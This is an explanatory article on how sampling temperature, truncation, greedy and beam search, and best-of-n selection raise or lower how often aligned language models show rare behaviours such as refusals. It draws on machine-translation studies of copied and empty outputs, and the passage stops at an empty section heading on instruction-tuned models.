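# How decoding and best-of-n selection change the frequency of rare behaviours in aligned language models

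## Rare behaviours, decoding methods and the question

A language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow a prompt, and a decoding method uses those probabilities to produce the one text that a user reads. Suppose an aligned model (one trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful outputs) gives an unwanted answer to some prompt in 1 of every 100 samples. How often will a user see that answer?

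If the product draws its outputs in the same way as the samples, each user has a 1% chance of seeing the unwanted answer, and there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 people who send the prompt will see it. A method that always takes the most probable next word returns the same text to everyone, so either all 100 people see the unwanted answer or none do. A method that draws 16 answers and returns the one a second model scores highest can make the unwanted answer rarer or more common, depending on how the second model scores it.

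### Probabilities and behaviours

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual size of that vocabulary at about 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. At each step the model takes the prompt and the tokens produced so far and computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and these are the probabilities of the next token. The probability of a whole output $y$ for a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the context of the tokens before it:

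$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The softmax never returns exactly zero, so every output has some probability, however strange or harmful it is. Most individual outputs are extremely improbable, including the best one. The most probable complete output for a prompt is called the mode, and sampling will almost never produce the mode of a long answer. Aboulalaâ compares the mode to a run of heads from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. All heads is the most probable sequence, but over 100 tosses it turns up less than once in 30,000 attempts.

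For this reason it makes little sense to ask how often one exact text appears. The useful unit is a behaviour: a set of outputs picked out by a yes-or-no test, such as "refuses" or "contains harmful advice". Its probability on a prompt is the sum over all the outputs that pass the test:

$$P(B \mid x) = \sum_{y \in B} P(y \mid x)$$

A behaviour is a set of texts, so one with a probability of 1% may consist of thousands of wordings or a single stock sentence. The mode, which is the single most probable text, can therefore belong to a behaviour that is rare overall.

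### From training data to output

Three rates describe how common a behaviour is. The training rate is the share of relevant training examples that show the behaviour. The sampled rate is the probability that a single output shows it on a given prompt, when the output is sampled from the model's unadjusted probabilities. The decoded rate is the probability that the output returned by a particular decoding method shows it on the same prompt. A decoding method suppresses a behaviour when the decoded rate is below the sampled rate, and amplifies it when the decoded rate is above.

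The training rate influences the sampled rate through pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to make the training texts as probable as possible. Aboulalaâ shows that this is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training texts and the model. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero only when the two are equal. In the ideal case, a behaviour found in 5% of the relevant examples would therefore have a sampled rate of 5%. Real models only approximate this, because no setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution of the language exactly, and because a model has to answer many prompts that never occurred in its training data by generalising from similar ones.

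In the next stage, preference training, people or a model standing in for them compare outputs and mark which they prefer. Developers often use these judgements to train a reward model, which gives any output a numerical score, and then train the language model further to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known version. The model before preference training is called the reference model. Preference training changes the model's parameters, which changes the sampled rate of a behaviour. To use invented figures, the rate might fall from 5% in the reference model to 1% in the aligned one.

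Decoding follows alignment and does not change the model's parameters. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the set of procedures that transform a model's output distributions into output sequences, and distinguishes it from alignment during training. The full sequence of rates is the training rate, the reference model's sampled rate, the aligned model's sampled rate and the decoded rate.

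Researchers can estimate a sampled rate for any model they can query, but rare behaviours need many queries. One hit in 100 samples is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere between about 0.03% and 5.4%. The training rate is harder to find because outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data. One way round this is to study a model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately train to show one known fault. The researchers then choose the training rate themselves.

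### The decoding methods

If the model gives three possible tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at some step, plain sampling draws one of them at random with those probabilities. It draws each later token the same way. This method defines the sampled rate.

Temperature is a setting $T$ that changes the probabilities before the draw. It raises each one to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

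$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the three probabilities stay the same. At $T = 0.5$ they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and values of $T$ above 1 bring them closer together. Greedy decoding is the limit as $T$ approaches zero. It always takes the most probable token, without random sampling, and many programming interfaces offer it as "temperature 0".

Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, so $k = 2$ leaves the first two tokens in the example with probabilities of two thirds and one third. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold $p$. In the example, a threshold of 0.85 removes the third token, while a threshold of 0.95 keeps it. The usual argument for truncation is that a long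 output would otherwise be likely to include an implausible token, and everything after that token builds on it. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, an output of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one.

Beam search looks more than one token ahead to try to come close to the mode, though it is not guaranteed to find it. At each step, it extends each of $k$ partial outputs by every possible token and keeps the $k$ most probable results. It then returns the complete output with the highest probability, often after adjusting for length.

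The remaining methods draw $n$ complete outputs and select one. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most frequent final answer. It suits questions with short answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. Best-of-n returns the output with the highest score, normally from a reward model.

Greedy decoding, beam search and majority voting are mode-seeking, meaning they look for the most probable output or the most frequent answer. Best-of-n with a reward model does not necessarily favour common outputs, because it ranks them by score, not by probability.

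### Which methods are in use in 2025 and 2026

The large commercial laboratories have moved towards sampling at temperature 1 and restricting developers' control over it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the company changed the default temperature in its web console from 0 to 1 in February 2025, to match the default in its API. In May 2025 it lowered the default top-p threshold from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models, which is still very light truncation. Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, the last released in June 2026, return an error when a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Some older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, still accept other values.

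Google did the same in stages. Its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives similar advice about top-p and top-k for all Gemini 3 models. With Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google deprecated all three settings. The API ignores them on these two models and will reject them on future ones. Developers who want more predictable outputs should write explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing text that precedes a conversation.

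The evidence on temperature for OpenAI's models is second-hand. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer quotes an error message stating that the model accepts only the default value of 1. According to a table that users compiled in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, most OpenAI reasoning models (those that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before the final answer) accept no sampling settings. The table lists GPT-5.2 as an exception when a developer turns its reasoning off.

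Users of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, choose their own decoding settings, and developers can only recommend them. For the reasoning mode of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the Qwen team recommends a temperature of 0.6, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 20. It tells users in capital letters not to use greedy decoding, which can degrade performance and produce "endless repetitions". In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, PhilippeEiffel complains that the documentation for the later Qwen3.6 contradicts itself, and quotes a line that gives a temperature of 1.0 for reasoning tasks with the thinking mode off.

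Greedy decoding is still in use. Wang and colleagues describe it as widely used, though their example, an early report on Gemini, predates Google's current advice. It also appeals to anyone who wants repeatable results, for instance when classifying texts or scoring a benchmark.

Beam search is still used mainly for tasks where the input largely determines the output. Aboulalaâ lists machine translation, speech recognition and summarisation, and considers beam search largely abandoned in chat and creative writing as of 2026. Aboulalaâ cites no source for this judgement about deployed systems, but Wang and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They say beam search works well when the length of the output is fairly predictable, as in translation, and badly in dialogue and stories.

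Selection among several outputs is harder to observe from outside. OpenAI offers a "pro" mode for its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models that does more work per request and combines it into one final answer. This description fits majority voting and best-of-n, but also other designs. Google no longer supports the setting that returned several candidate answers from one Gemini call. Developers can still implement majority voting or best-of-n with any of these models by sending the same prompt many times and choosing among the replies.

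A person using a current commercial chat model therefore probably sees the 1-in-100 answer at close to its sampled rate, if the defaults of 2025 still hold. Filters can lower that rate. Anthropic, for example, runs safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5 that can stop a response while the model is generating it. The decoded rate can differ much more from the sampled rate in open-weight models run at low temperature, translation systems that use beam search, benchmarks scored with greedy decoding, and any product that selects among several drafts.

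### The three questions

Whether a decoding or selection method favours common outputs depends on whether it selects for likely tokens, likely whole texts, frequent final answers or high scores. An answer sampled 1% of the time may therefore almost disappear under one method but not under another.

How does the effect of decoding and best-of-n selection depend on a behaviour's frequency? A behaviour sampled 1% of the time may be affected quite differently from one sampled 40% of the time. Two behaviours with the same sampled rate may also be affected differently if one has a single fixed wording and the other has thousands. The behaviour's rate in the training data is also relevant, since a developer who removes half of the bad examples from a data set would want to know how that changes the outputs people receive.

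Suppressing a rare behaviour seems desirable when that behaviour is harmful advice, but it makes a model less safe when the behaviour is refusing a dangerous prompt that the model usually answers. Decoding also affects safety testing. A laboratory that evaluates a model with greedy decoding and then releases it at temperature 1 could find no unwanted answers on a prompt where one user in a hundred will receive one.

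## Greedy decoding, low temperature and truncation

The simplest case is a behaviour that depends on a single token. Suppose a model always starts its answer to some prompt with either "Sorry", after which it always refuses, or "Sure", after which it always complies. If "Sorry" has probability $p$, sampling produces a refusal with probability $p$. Greedy decoding, temperature and truncation all act on next-token probabilities, so their effect on the refusal rate is the same as their effect on $p$.

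### Greedy decoding and temperature

Greedy decoding takes the more probable word, so the decoded rate of refusal is 0 when $p$ is below one half and 1 when $p$ is above it. A rise in the sampled rate from 49% to 51% therefore takes the share of users who see the refusal from none to all. At exactly one half, the result depends on how the software breaks ties.

Temperature has a more gradual effect. With two options, the temperature formula becomes:

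$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

Temperature raises the odds $p/(1-p)$ to the power $1/T$, so a temperature of 0.5 squares them. A refusal with a sampled rate of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. Squaring makes them 1 to 81, and the refusal rate falls to 1 in 82, or about 1.2%.

| Sampled rate ($T = 1$) | $T = 0.7$ | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 0$ (greedy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0014 | 0.0001 | 0 |
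| 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.230 | 0.155 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |
| 0.6 | 0.641 | 0.692 | 1 |

Lowering the temperature reduces the rates of rarer behaviours by a larger proportion. When $p$ is small, the denominator is close to 1, so $p_T$ is roughly $p^{1/T}$ and the fraction of the original rate that remains is roughly $p^{1/T - 1}$. At $T = 0.5$ that fraction is about $p$ itself. A behaviour with an original rate of 1% keeps about 1% of that rate, while one with an original rate of 30% keeps about half.

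Low temperature makes a rare behaviour rarer without eliminating it. If the model refuses the prompt 1% of the time at $T = 1$ and 100,000 people send it, about 1,000 of them see a refusal. At $T = 0.7$ about 140 do, and at $T = 0.5$ about 10. A tester would need about 9,800 samples on average to find one refusal at $T = 0.5$, compared with 100 at $T = 1$. At $T = 2$, the refusal rate rises to about 9%.

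### Truncation

If $A$ is the set of tokens that a truncation rule keeps, the new probabilities are:

$$q(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} & \text{if } v \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. In their definition, $A$ only has to reach the threshold. Suppose "Sure" has probability 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1. With a threshold of 0.9, "Sure" is enough and the decoded rate of refusal is 0. With a threshold of 0.95, the set has to include both words and the decoded rate stays at 10%. With two options and a threshold $c$, top-p therefore removes the less likely option if its probability is $1 - c$ or less, and otherwise leaves its rate unchanged.

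Even light truncation can remove a rare behaviour of this kind. At the default top-p threshold of 0.99 that Anthropic adopted in 2025, if the model is choosing between two tokens, one with a probability of 1% or less never appears. A user of a commercial model with this default would therefore see a 1-in-100 answer at close to its untruncated sampling rate only if the answer did not depend on one such token. When there are more than two possible tokens, a token survives top-p if the tokens ranked above it have a total probability below the threshold. A 1% token can then survive a threshold of 0.99 if there are enough tokens ranked below it.

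Other rules put the cut-off elsewhere. Top-k sampling with $k$ of 2 or more leaves a choice between two tokens unchanged. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes min-p sampling, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's, and epsilon sampling, which keeps every token above a fixed probability. In a choice between two tokens, min-p sampling with a fraction of 0.1 removes a token whose probability is below about 9%.

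Rescaling raises the probability of the tokens that remain after truncation. Top-p with a threshold of 0.9 keeps at least 90% of the probability, so no remaining token's probability can rise by more than about 11% of its original value. Top-k has no such limit, because the top $k$ tokens may hold only a small part of the total probability. Holtzman and colleagues point out that a large $k$ can keep unsuitable tokens and make them more likely.

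When a developer uses both temperature and truncation, their order can change how often a rare option appears. Aboulalaâ gives the conventional order as temperature, top-k and then top-p. With the 0.9/0.1 split, a temperature of 0.5 first lowers the rare option to 1.2%, and top-p at 0.95 then removes it. In the reverse order, top-p keeps both options and the rare option's decoded rate is 1.2%. In the conventional order, at the Qwen team's recommended temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95, the rarer of two options needs a sampled rate above about 15% to appear at all.

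### Average rates and rates on each prompt

These calculations apply to one prompt, whereas a benchmark result is usually an average over many. The average decoded rate is calculated by finding the decoded rate for each prompt and then averaging. Putting the average sampled rate into the temperature formula usually gives the wrong answer.

The table below shows four sets of prompts, each with an average sampled refusal rate of 1%. On each prompt, the model still chooses between two opening words.

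| How the refusals are distributed | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.5$ | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time on every prompt | 1% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 40% of the time on 1 prompt in 40 | 1% | 0.77% | 0% |
| 60% of the time on 1 prompt in 60 | 1% | 1.15% | 1.67% |
| Every time on 1 prompt in 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If the model has only two options, refusing or complying, greedy decoding always picks the more likely one. The average refusal rate then equals the share of prompts that the model would refuse more than half the time under sampling. Greedy decoding therefore eliminates rare refusals that are spread evenly over all prompts, but has no effect if the model always refuses one prompt in a hundred and never refuses the others. Between these extremes, it can make refusals more common. The increase is always less than double, because every prompt refused under greedy decoding was already refused more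 than half the time under sampling.

Drawing many samples from each prompt can distinguish between these four cases, whereas drawing one sample per prompt only estimates the average.

Aboulalaâ makes a related argument for sampling over greedy decoding. If a continuation is correct in 45% of similar contexts, the model should produce it 45% of the time, and a model that always produces it will over-represent it. Greedy decoding could produce it at the right rate only if the model could distinguish the 45% of contexts where the continuation is correct from the rest.

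### More than two options

Greedy decoding always returns the most probable option, even when there are several options and its probability is well below one half. Suppose "Sorry" has probability 0.3 and three helpful openings have probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2. The model complies in 70% of samples at $T = 1$, but greedy decoding always produces a refusal. Lowering the temperature to $T = 0.5$ raises the refusal rate from 30% to about 35%.

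Greedy decoding can select a much rarer behaviour in the same way. If the refusal opening "Sorry" has probability 0.1 and 18 helpful openings share the remaining 0.9 equally, each helpful opening has a probability of only 0.05. Greedy decoding then raises the refusal rate from 10% to 100%, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 18%. This could affect real refusals if a model begins them with a stock phrase but begins helpful answers in many different ways.

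At $T = 0.5$ there is a simple test for whether a token gains or loses. Its new probability is $p(v)^2$ divided by the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, so it gains when

$$p(v) > \sum_u p(u)^2$$

In the example with four openings, the sum is 0.255. "Sorry" gains because its probability, 0.3, is above the sum, and the other three lose. The sum is small where the model spreads its probability over many tokens, so even a fairly improbable token can gain from low temperature there.

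Low temperature and truncation reduce a behaviour more when its probability is split among several openings. Suppose "Sure" has probability 0.9 and ten different refusal openings have probability 0.01 each. A temperature of 0.5 cuts the refusal rate from 10% to about 0.12%, a tenth of what it would be if every refusal began with "Sorry". Top-p of 0.95 alone keeps five of the ten openings and lowers the refusal rate to about 5%, but the rate would stay at 10% if every refusal began the same way.

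### Behaviours that depend on many tokens

Some behaviours can occur at any point in a long answer. If a model sampled at $T = 1$ has a 1% chance of writing an insult at each of 100 positions, and the positions are independent, 63% of answers contain at least one insult. At $T = 0.5$ the chance at each position falls to 0.01%, and only about 1% of answers contain one. Under greedy decoding none do. Low temperature and greedy decoding suppress the behaviour, even though most samples at $T = 1$ show it, because it is improbable at every step.

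Low temperature and greedy decoding can make a behaviour more frequent when it requires a series of likely tokens. Suppose an answer is a complete recipe only if the model chooses a particular token at each of ten steps, and that token always has probability 0.8. At temperature 1, only 11% of samples are complete. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this to 55%, and greedy decoding raises it to 100%. So when a behaviour depends on several tokens, these methods may not suppress it even if it appears in fewer than half of samples.

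Token-level temperature also adjusts the probabilities of early tokens without accounting for the continuations they lead to. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example with two-token answers made from the letters a and b. The first letter is b with probability 0.4. After b, both letters are equally likely, while after a, the second letter is a 90% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 lowers the share of answers that start with b from 40% to 30.8%. Squaring the probabilities of the four complete answers and rescaling them lowers it to 21.3%, because neither complete answer that starts with b is very probable. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that the two operations differ in general and calls the belief that they are equivalent a common misconception. *Power-SMC* (2026) traces the difference to rescaling, which temperature does at every token and the whole-answer method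 does only once.

### Truncation as a correction of model error

The main argument for truncation is that a model's least likely tokens often reflect errors in its probabilities. Holtzman and colleagues made this case with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding methods. Plain sampling often produced incoherent text, to which the model assigned a lower probability than it did to human writing. They attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that were individually improbable but together appeared too often. Top-p sampling produced text whose probability under the model was closest to that of human writing.

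Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, offer an explanation for the tail. They treat the model's next-token distribution $P_\theta$ as a mixture of the true distribution of the language, $P^*$, and a nearly uniform distribution $Q$:

$$P_\theta = \lambda P^* + (1 - \lambda) Q$$

Training penalises the model by $-\log P_\theta$ of each token that occurs, and this penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Giving every token a little probability prevents very large penalties and otherwise raises the loss only slightly. This is harmful in generation, because the model may sample a token that has probability only for this reason. On this view, truncation is meant to remove $Q$ and keep the tokens that $P^*$ allows.

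In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove that a probability threshold can remove every token whose true probability is zero, provided the model never gives a token less than a fraction $e^{-\delta}$ of its true probability. Under this condition, the tokens that can occur hold at least $e^{-\delta}$ of the model's total probability. At most $1 - e^{-\delta}$ is left for the other tokens, so a threshold at or above $1 - e^{-\delta}$ removes them all. For example, if the model always gives tokens at least 95% of their true probability, a threshold of 5% is sufficient.

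The same threshold also removes every genuine token to which the model gives less than 5%. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that no method that uses only a threshold can avoid this. If the model gives an implausible token a higher probability than a good one, no threshold can remove only the implausible one. The argument from model error therefore justifies removing nonsense, but gives no reason to think that a refusal with a probability of 1% is a mistake.

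Top-p can remove fairly probable tokens when one option dominates. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after a document that began with "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 excluded every other token, including those that would name a different Donald. They warn that truncation may stop models from discussing topics or names that are already rare. Truncation can also keep a model repeating itself. When they repeated the last three tokens of a prompt five more times, the large version of GPT-2 went on repeating them in 47% of completions with top-p and 23% with epsilon sampling. They attribute this to top-p often leaving only the token that continued the repetition.

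In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five open models over human-written passages from fiction, Wikipedia and news reports, and checked at each position whether truncation would have excluded the word the author used.

| Rule | Model probability removed | Human tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| top-k, $k = 10$ | 18% | 18.8% |
| top-k, $k = 50$ | 8% | 8.1% |
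| top-p, 0.9 | 8% | 8.8% |
| top-p, 0.95 | 4% | 4.7% |
| epsilon, 0.0003 | 4% | 4.2% |

The two columns nearly match, which suggests that the tail contains many legitimate choices. If the removed probability consisted mostly of errors, human authors would have chosen those tokens much less often than the models predicted. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that an aggregate match does not show that the models' probabilities are accurate. Their test also gives the models human text to continue at every position, so it cannot measure how badly a model's output degrades after one of its own mistakes, which was the problem with GPT-2.

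Truncation mainly removes words that carry meaning. In a separate test on three sizes of GPT-2, top-k with $k = 50$ removed 24.4% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but 2.7% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of". If truncation removes even one token of a text, the model cannot generate that text, so truncation is more likely to eliminate a behaviour with a single fixed wording than one the model can express in many ways.

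Epsilon sampling at 0.0003 kept about as many tokens on average as top-p at 0.9, but removed less than half as many of the tokens that humans chose. In a two-way choice where refusal has a 1% probability, epsilon sampling would also keep the refusal, which top-p at 0.99 removes.

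## How beam search can favour a rare behaviour

Greedy decoding can select a rare refusal if the refusal has one stock opening and helpful answers have many. Beam search compares longer stretches of text, so a similar effect can occur with whole answers, even when the rare behaviour starts with an improbable word. If a common behaviour's probability is split among thousands of wordings, the most probable output may be the text of a rare behaviour that has only one wording and so keeps all its probability in that text.

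### How beam width changes the result

Suppose the first token of an answer starts a common behaviour with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1. After the rare start, every later token is certain, so the rare behaviour has only one wording, with probability 0.1. After the common start, each of the next ten tokens is one of two equally likely options, so the common behaviour has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ wordings, each with a probability of about 0.0009. Sampling produces the common behaviour 90% of the time, but the most probable single output is the rare one, which is about 114 times as probable as any other.

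Beam search returns the rare output only if it stays in the beam during the early steps, when the common partial outputs are still few and probable. The table shows where the rare output would rank if the beam dropped nothing.

| Step | Common partial outputs | Probability of each | Rank of the rare output (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 | 0.9 | 2nd |
| 1st split | 2 | 0.45 | 3rd |
| 2nd split | 4 | 0.225 | 5th |
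| 3rd split | 8 | 0.1125 | 9th |
| 4th split | 16 | 0.056 | 1st |
| 10th split | 1,024 | 0.0009 | 1st |

A beam of width 8 holds the rare output after the second split. At the third split there are nine candidates, and the rare one is the least probable, so the beam drops it and eventually returns the common behaviour. A beam of width 9 keeps all nine. At the fourth split the probability of each common candidate halves, so the rare output becomes the most probable and remains so. Sampling produces the rare behaviour 10% of the time, but beam search never returns it at width 8 and always returns it at width 9.

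With this pattern of splits, a beam whose width $k$ is a power of two, up to 1,024, returns the rare output if that output's sampled rate is above $1/(k+1)$. This threshold is 50% for greedy decoding, 20% at width 4 and 1.5% at width 64. A behaviour with a sampled rate of 1% needs a width of 65. Beams used in practice are much narrower. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) considers widths of 2 to 5 usually sufficient, and *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) gives 3 to 5 as typical small values.

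A narrow beam can still favour a very rare behaviour if the common one splits early into many continuations. If a rare output had a probability of 1% and the common opening led to 100 equally likely second tokens, each of the common partial outputs would have a probability of 0.99%. A beam of width 2 would then return the rare output.

Token-level temperature has the opposite effect in the ten-split example. At $T = 0.5$ it cuts the rare behaviour's frequency from 10% to 1.2%, because only the first token of the rare output is uncertain. Squaring the probabilities of the complete outputs and rescaling them would instead raise the frequency to about 93%.

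### Copied sentences in machine translation

The best evidence for this effect comes from work on machine translation that predates chat models. Researchers had noticed that translations became worse when the beam was too wide, although wider beams found more probable translations. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) traced much of the problem to training pairs in which the supposed translation largely repeated the source sentence. These copies made up between 1.1% and 2.0% of the pairs in their English–German and English–French training data. Ott and colleagues counted a pair as a copy if at least half of the distinct words across the two sentences appeared in both, ignoring punctuation and numbers.

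Beam search produced copies more often than they appeared in the training data. On English–French, copies made up 2.6% of outputs at width 1, 2.9% at width 5, 3.2% at width 10 and 3.5% at width 20. The rate at width 1, which is greedy decoding, was already above the training range, so beam width cannot explain the whole excess. Copying may have been concentrated on certain sentences, where it was the most probable option from the start.

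The token probabilities followed the same pattern as in the worked example. The English–French model gave the first word of a copy a low average probability, which matched the rate of copies in training. After about three copied words, each further word was almost certain. A narrow beam usually dropped the copy at the first word, while a wider one kept it long enough to score higher than the genuine translations.

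Ott and colleagues then tested the effect of copies directly. They took about 270,000 English–German pairs that contained no copies, replaced a chosen share of the translations with their source sentences, and trained a new model for each share. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores translations from 0 to 100 by how many words and short word sequences they share with a human reference, and penalises translations that are too short. A copied English sentence scores close to zero because it shares almost nothing with a German reference. With 1% copies, the score at width 20 was 3.3 points lower than with clean training data. With 10%, the score fell by more than half at every beam width except 1 (greedy decoding).

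When Ott and colleagues sampled from the same models and counted any output that overlapped with the source by at least half as a copy, the copy rate matched the rate in the training data. Exact copies alone were too rare in the samples when the training data contained few copies, and too common when it contained many. The models had learned roughly how often to copy, but had divided the probability among exact copies and near-copies that never occurred in training. The excess copying at large beam widths therefore came mainly from the search. Beam search can also favour the more common option, as it did when the same researchers swapped single words at known rates.

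Filtering the training data and rejecting finished translations that overlapped with the source by half or more each greatly reduced the damage from wide beams. Using both gave the best result, 0.5 BLEU above the original system.

### Empty translations

Beam search usually misses the mode, so its outputs do not show how bad the mode can be. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the exact mode for each of 2,169 English sentences under a German translation model. Adding a token always lowers the probability of an output, so their search can abandon a partial translation as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete translation found so far.

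| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, with the end-of-text token coming first. Among sentences longer than 40 tokens, almost all had an empty translation as the most probable one. Beam search gave good translations because it failed to find these empty ones, and even with a beam width of 100, it missed the most probable translation 53.6% of the time.

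An empty output is an extreme case of a behaviour with one wording, since it consists of a single token. The probability of any other translation is the product of many token probabilities, so it drops at each step where the model is unsure. Even when Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty outputs by requiring translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable translations were still only 30% to 50% as long. Dividing the log-probability by the length corrected the lengths, but exact search still scored slightly below an ordinary beam of width 10.

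### Bad modes, model error or contaminated data

Stahlberg and Byrne's explanation was that the model gives too much probability to short translations. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that the fault lies at least partly in choosing the mode, which is what MAP decoding tries to find. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. On sentences held out from the training data, the beam search output appeared among the 1,000 samples for 54.3% to 92.2% of inputs, depending on the language pair. On separate test sets, the figure was 44.3% to 49.3% for German and only 4.8% to 8.4% for Nepali and Sinhala. If even the beam output is this rare, the mode, which Eikema and Aziz call "essentially arbitrary", is a poor guide to what the model usually produces.

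Empty translations were also rare among the samples. On the test sets, between 2.8% and 33.3% of inputs produced at least one empty sample, and those inputs produced about 1.2 empty samples each on average. So on average, at most about 0.04% of samples were empty. In Stahlberg and Byrne's model, the most probable translation was empty more than a thousand times as often, though the comparison is rough because the models were different.

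The samples also matched human translations fairly well in length and word choice, and in most cases better than beam outputs did, which supports the view that the models had learned the overall distribution. But individual samples were on average worse translations than beam outputs, by up to 14.4 points on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a reference, so the models still gave substantial probability to poor translations. A competent translator would never return an empty translation, so even a 0.04% rate of empty samples must come from an error in the model or its data.

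A third explanation is that a small amount of bad data can spoil the mode of a model that has learned its data perfectly. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, consider a prompt with $N$ equally likely good outputs. In a share $\varepsilon$ of the training examples, one of $M$ equally likely bad outputs replaces the good one. Each good output then has probability $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ and each bad one $\varepsilon/M$, so the mode is bad when

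$$\varepsilon > \frac{M}{M+N}$$

If a short sentence has 20 valid translations and 10 possible bad outputs, more than a third of the data would have to be bad for the mode to be bad. For a scientific abstract with $2^{100}$ valid versions, a share of about $8 \times 10^{-30}$ is enough. One bad example in a trillion would therefore make the mode bad, although a user who sampled from the model would see a bad output once in a trillion times. The formula also covers the worked example, where there are 1,024 common outputs and one rare output, which becomes the mode at a sampled rate of about 0.1%.

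Varied noise has the reverse effect. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a 1 in 10 chance of being misspelled. Almost every sampled story contains an error, but the mode, the single most probable story, has none, just as all heads is the most probable sequence in Aboulalaâ's coin example. Searching for the mode therefore removes a fault that appears in nearly every sample but can take many forms, and brings out a very rare fault that always takes the same form.

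This argument proves that contamination can spoil the mode, but it doesn't prove that contamination explains the empty translations. In *Digging Errors in NMT*, Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021) found that the mode was empty for 64.7% of sentences under their standard English–German model, but for only 34.9% when they trained without label smoothing. Label smoothing teaches the model to give some probability to every token, including wrong ones, and so to the end marker at the start of a translation. BLEU hardly changed, at 27.2 with label smoothing and 26.8 without it. Both models used the same sentence pairs, so contaminated data cannot be the only cause. Adding machine translations of the training sentences cut the rate of empty modes to 0.9%, perhaps because machine translations vary less than human ones, so the model divides its probability among fewer wordings.

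Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, tested the effect of having many valid answers by using models with the same architecture for translation and for grammar correction, which allows far fewer valid answers. Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped sharply, while grammar correction quality levelled off at a width of about 10. Above width 10, beam search found the mode for every grammar sentence, and that mode held about 40% of the probability on average. In translation, even a width of 500 missed the mode for more than 20% of sentences. The comparison is limited as evidence about copying, because in grammar correction a near-copy of the source is usually almost right.

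The three explanations are compatible. For copying, the training data contained the bad output, the models learned its rate correctly, and beam search amplified it. For empty translations, the model's training clearly contributed. In both cases the bad output had a low probability and became the single most likely output only because the good translations were so varied. Filtering the data or changing the training method lowers the probability of the bad output, while sampling avoids the problem by returning the bad output only as often as its probability under the model.

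### Instruction-tuned models

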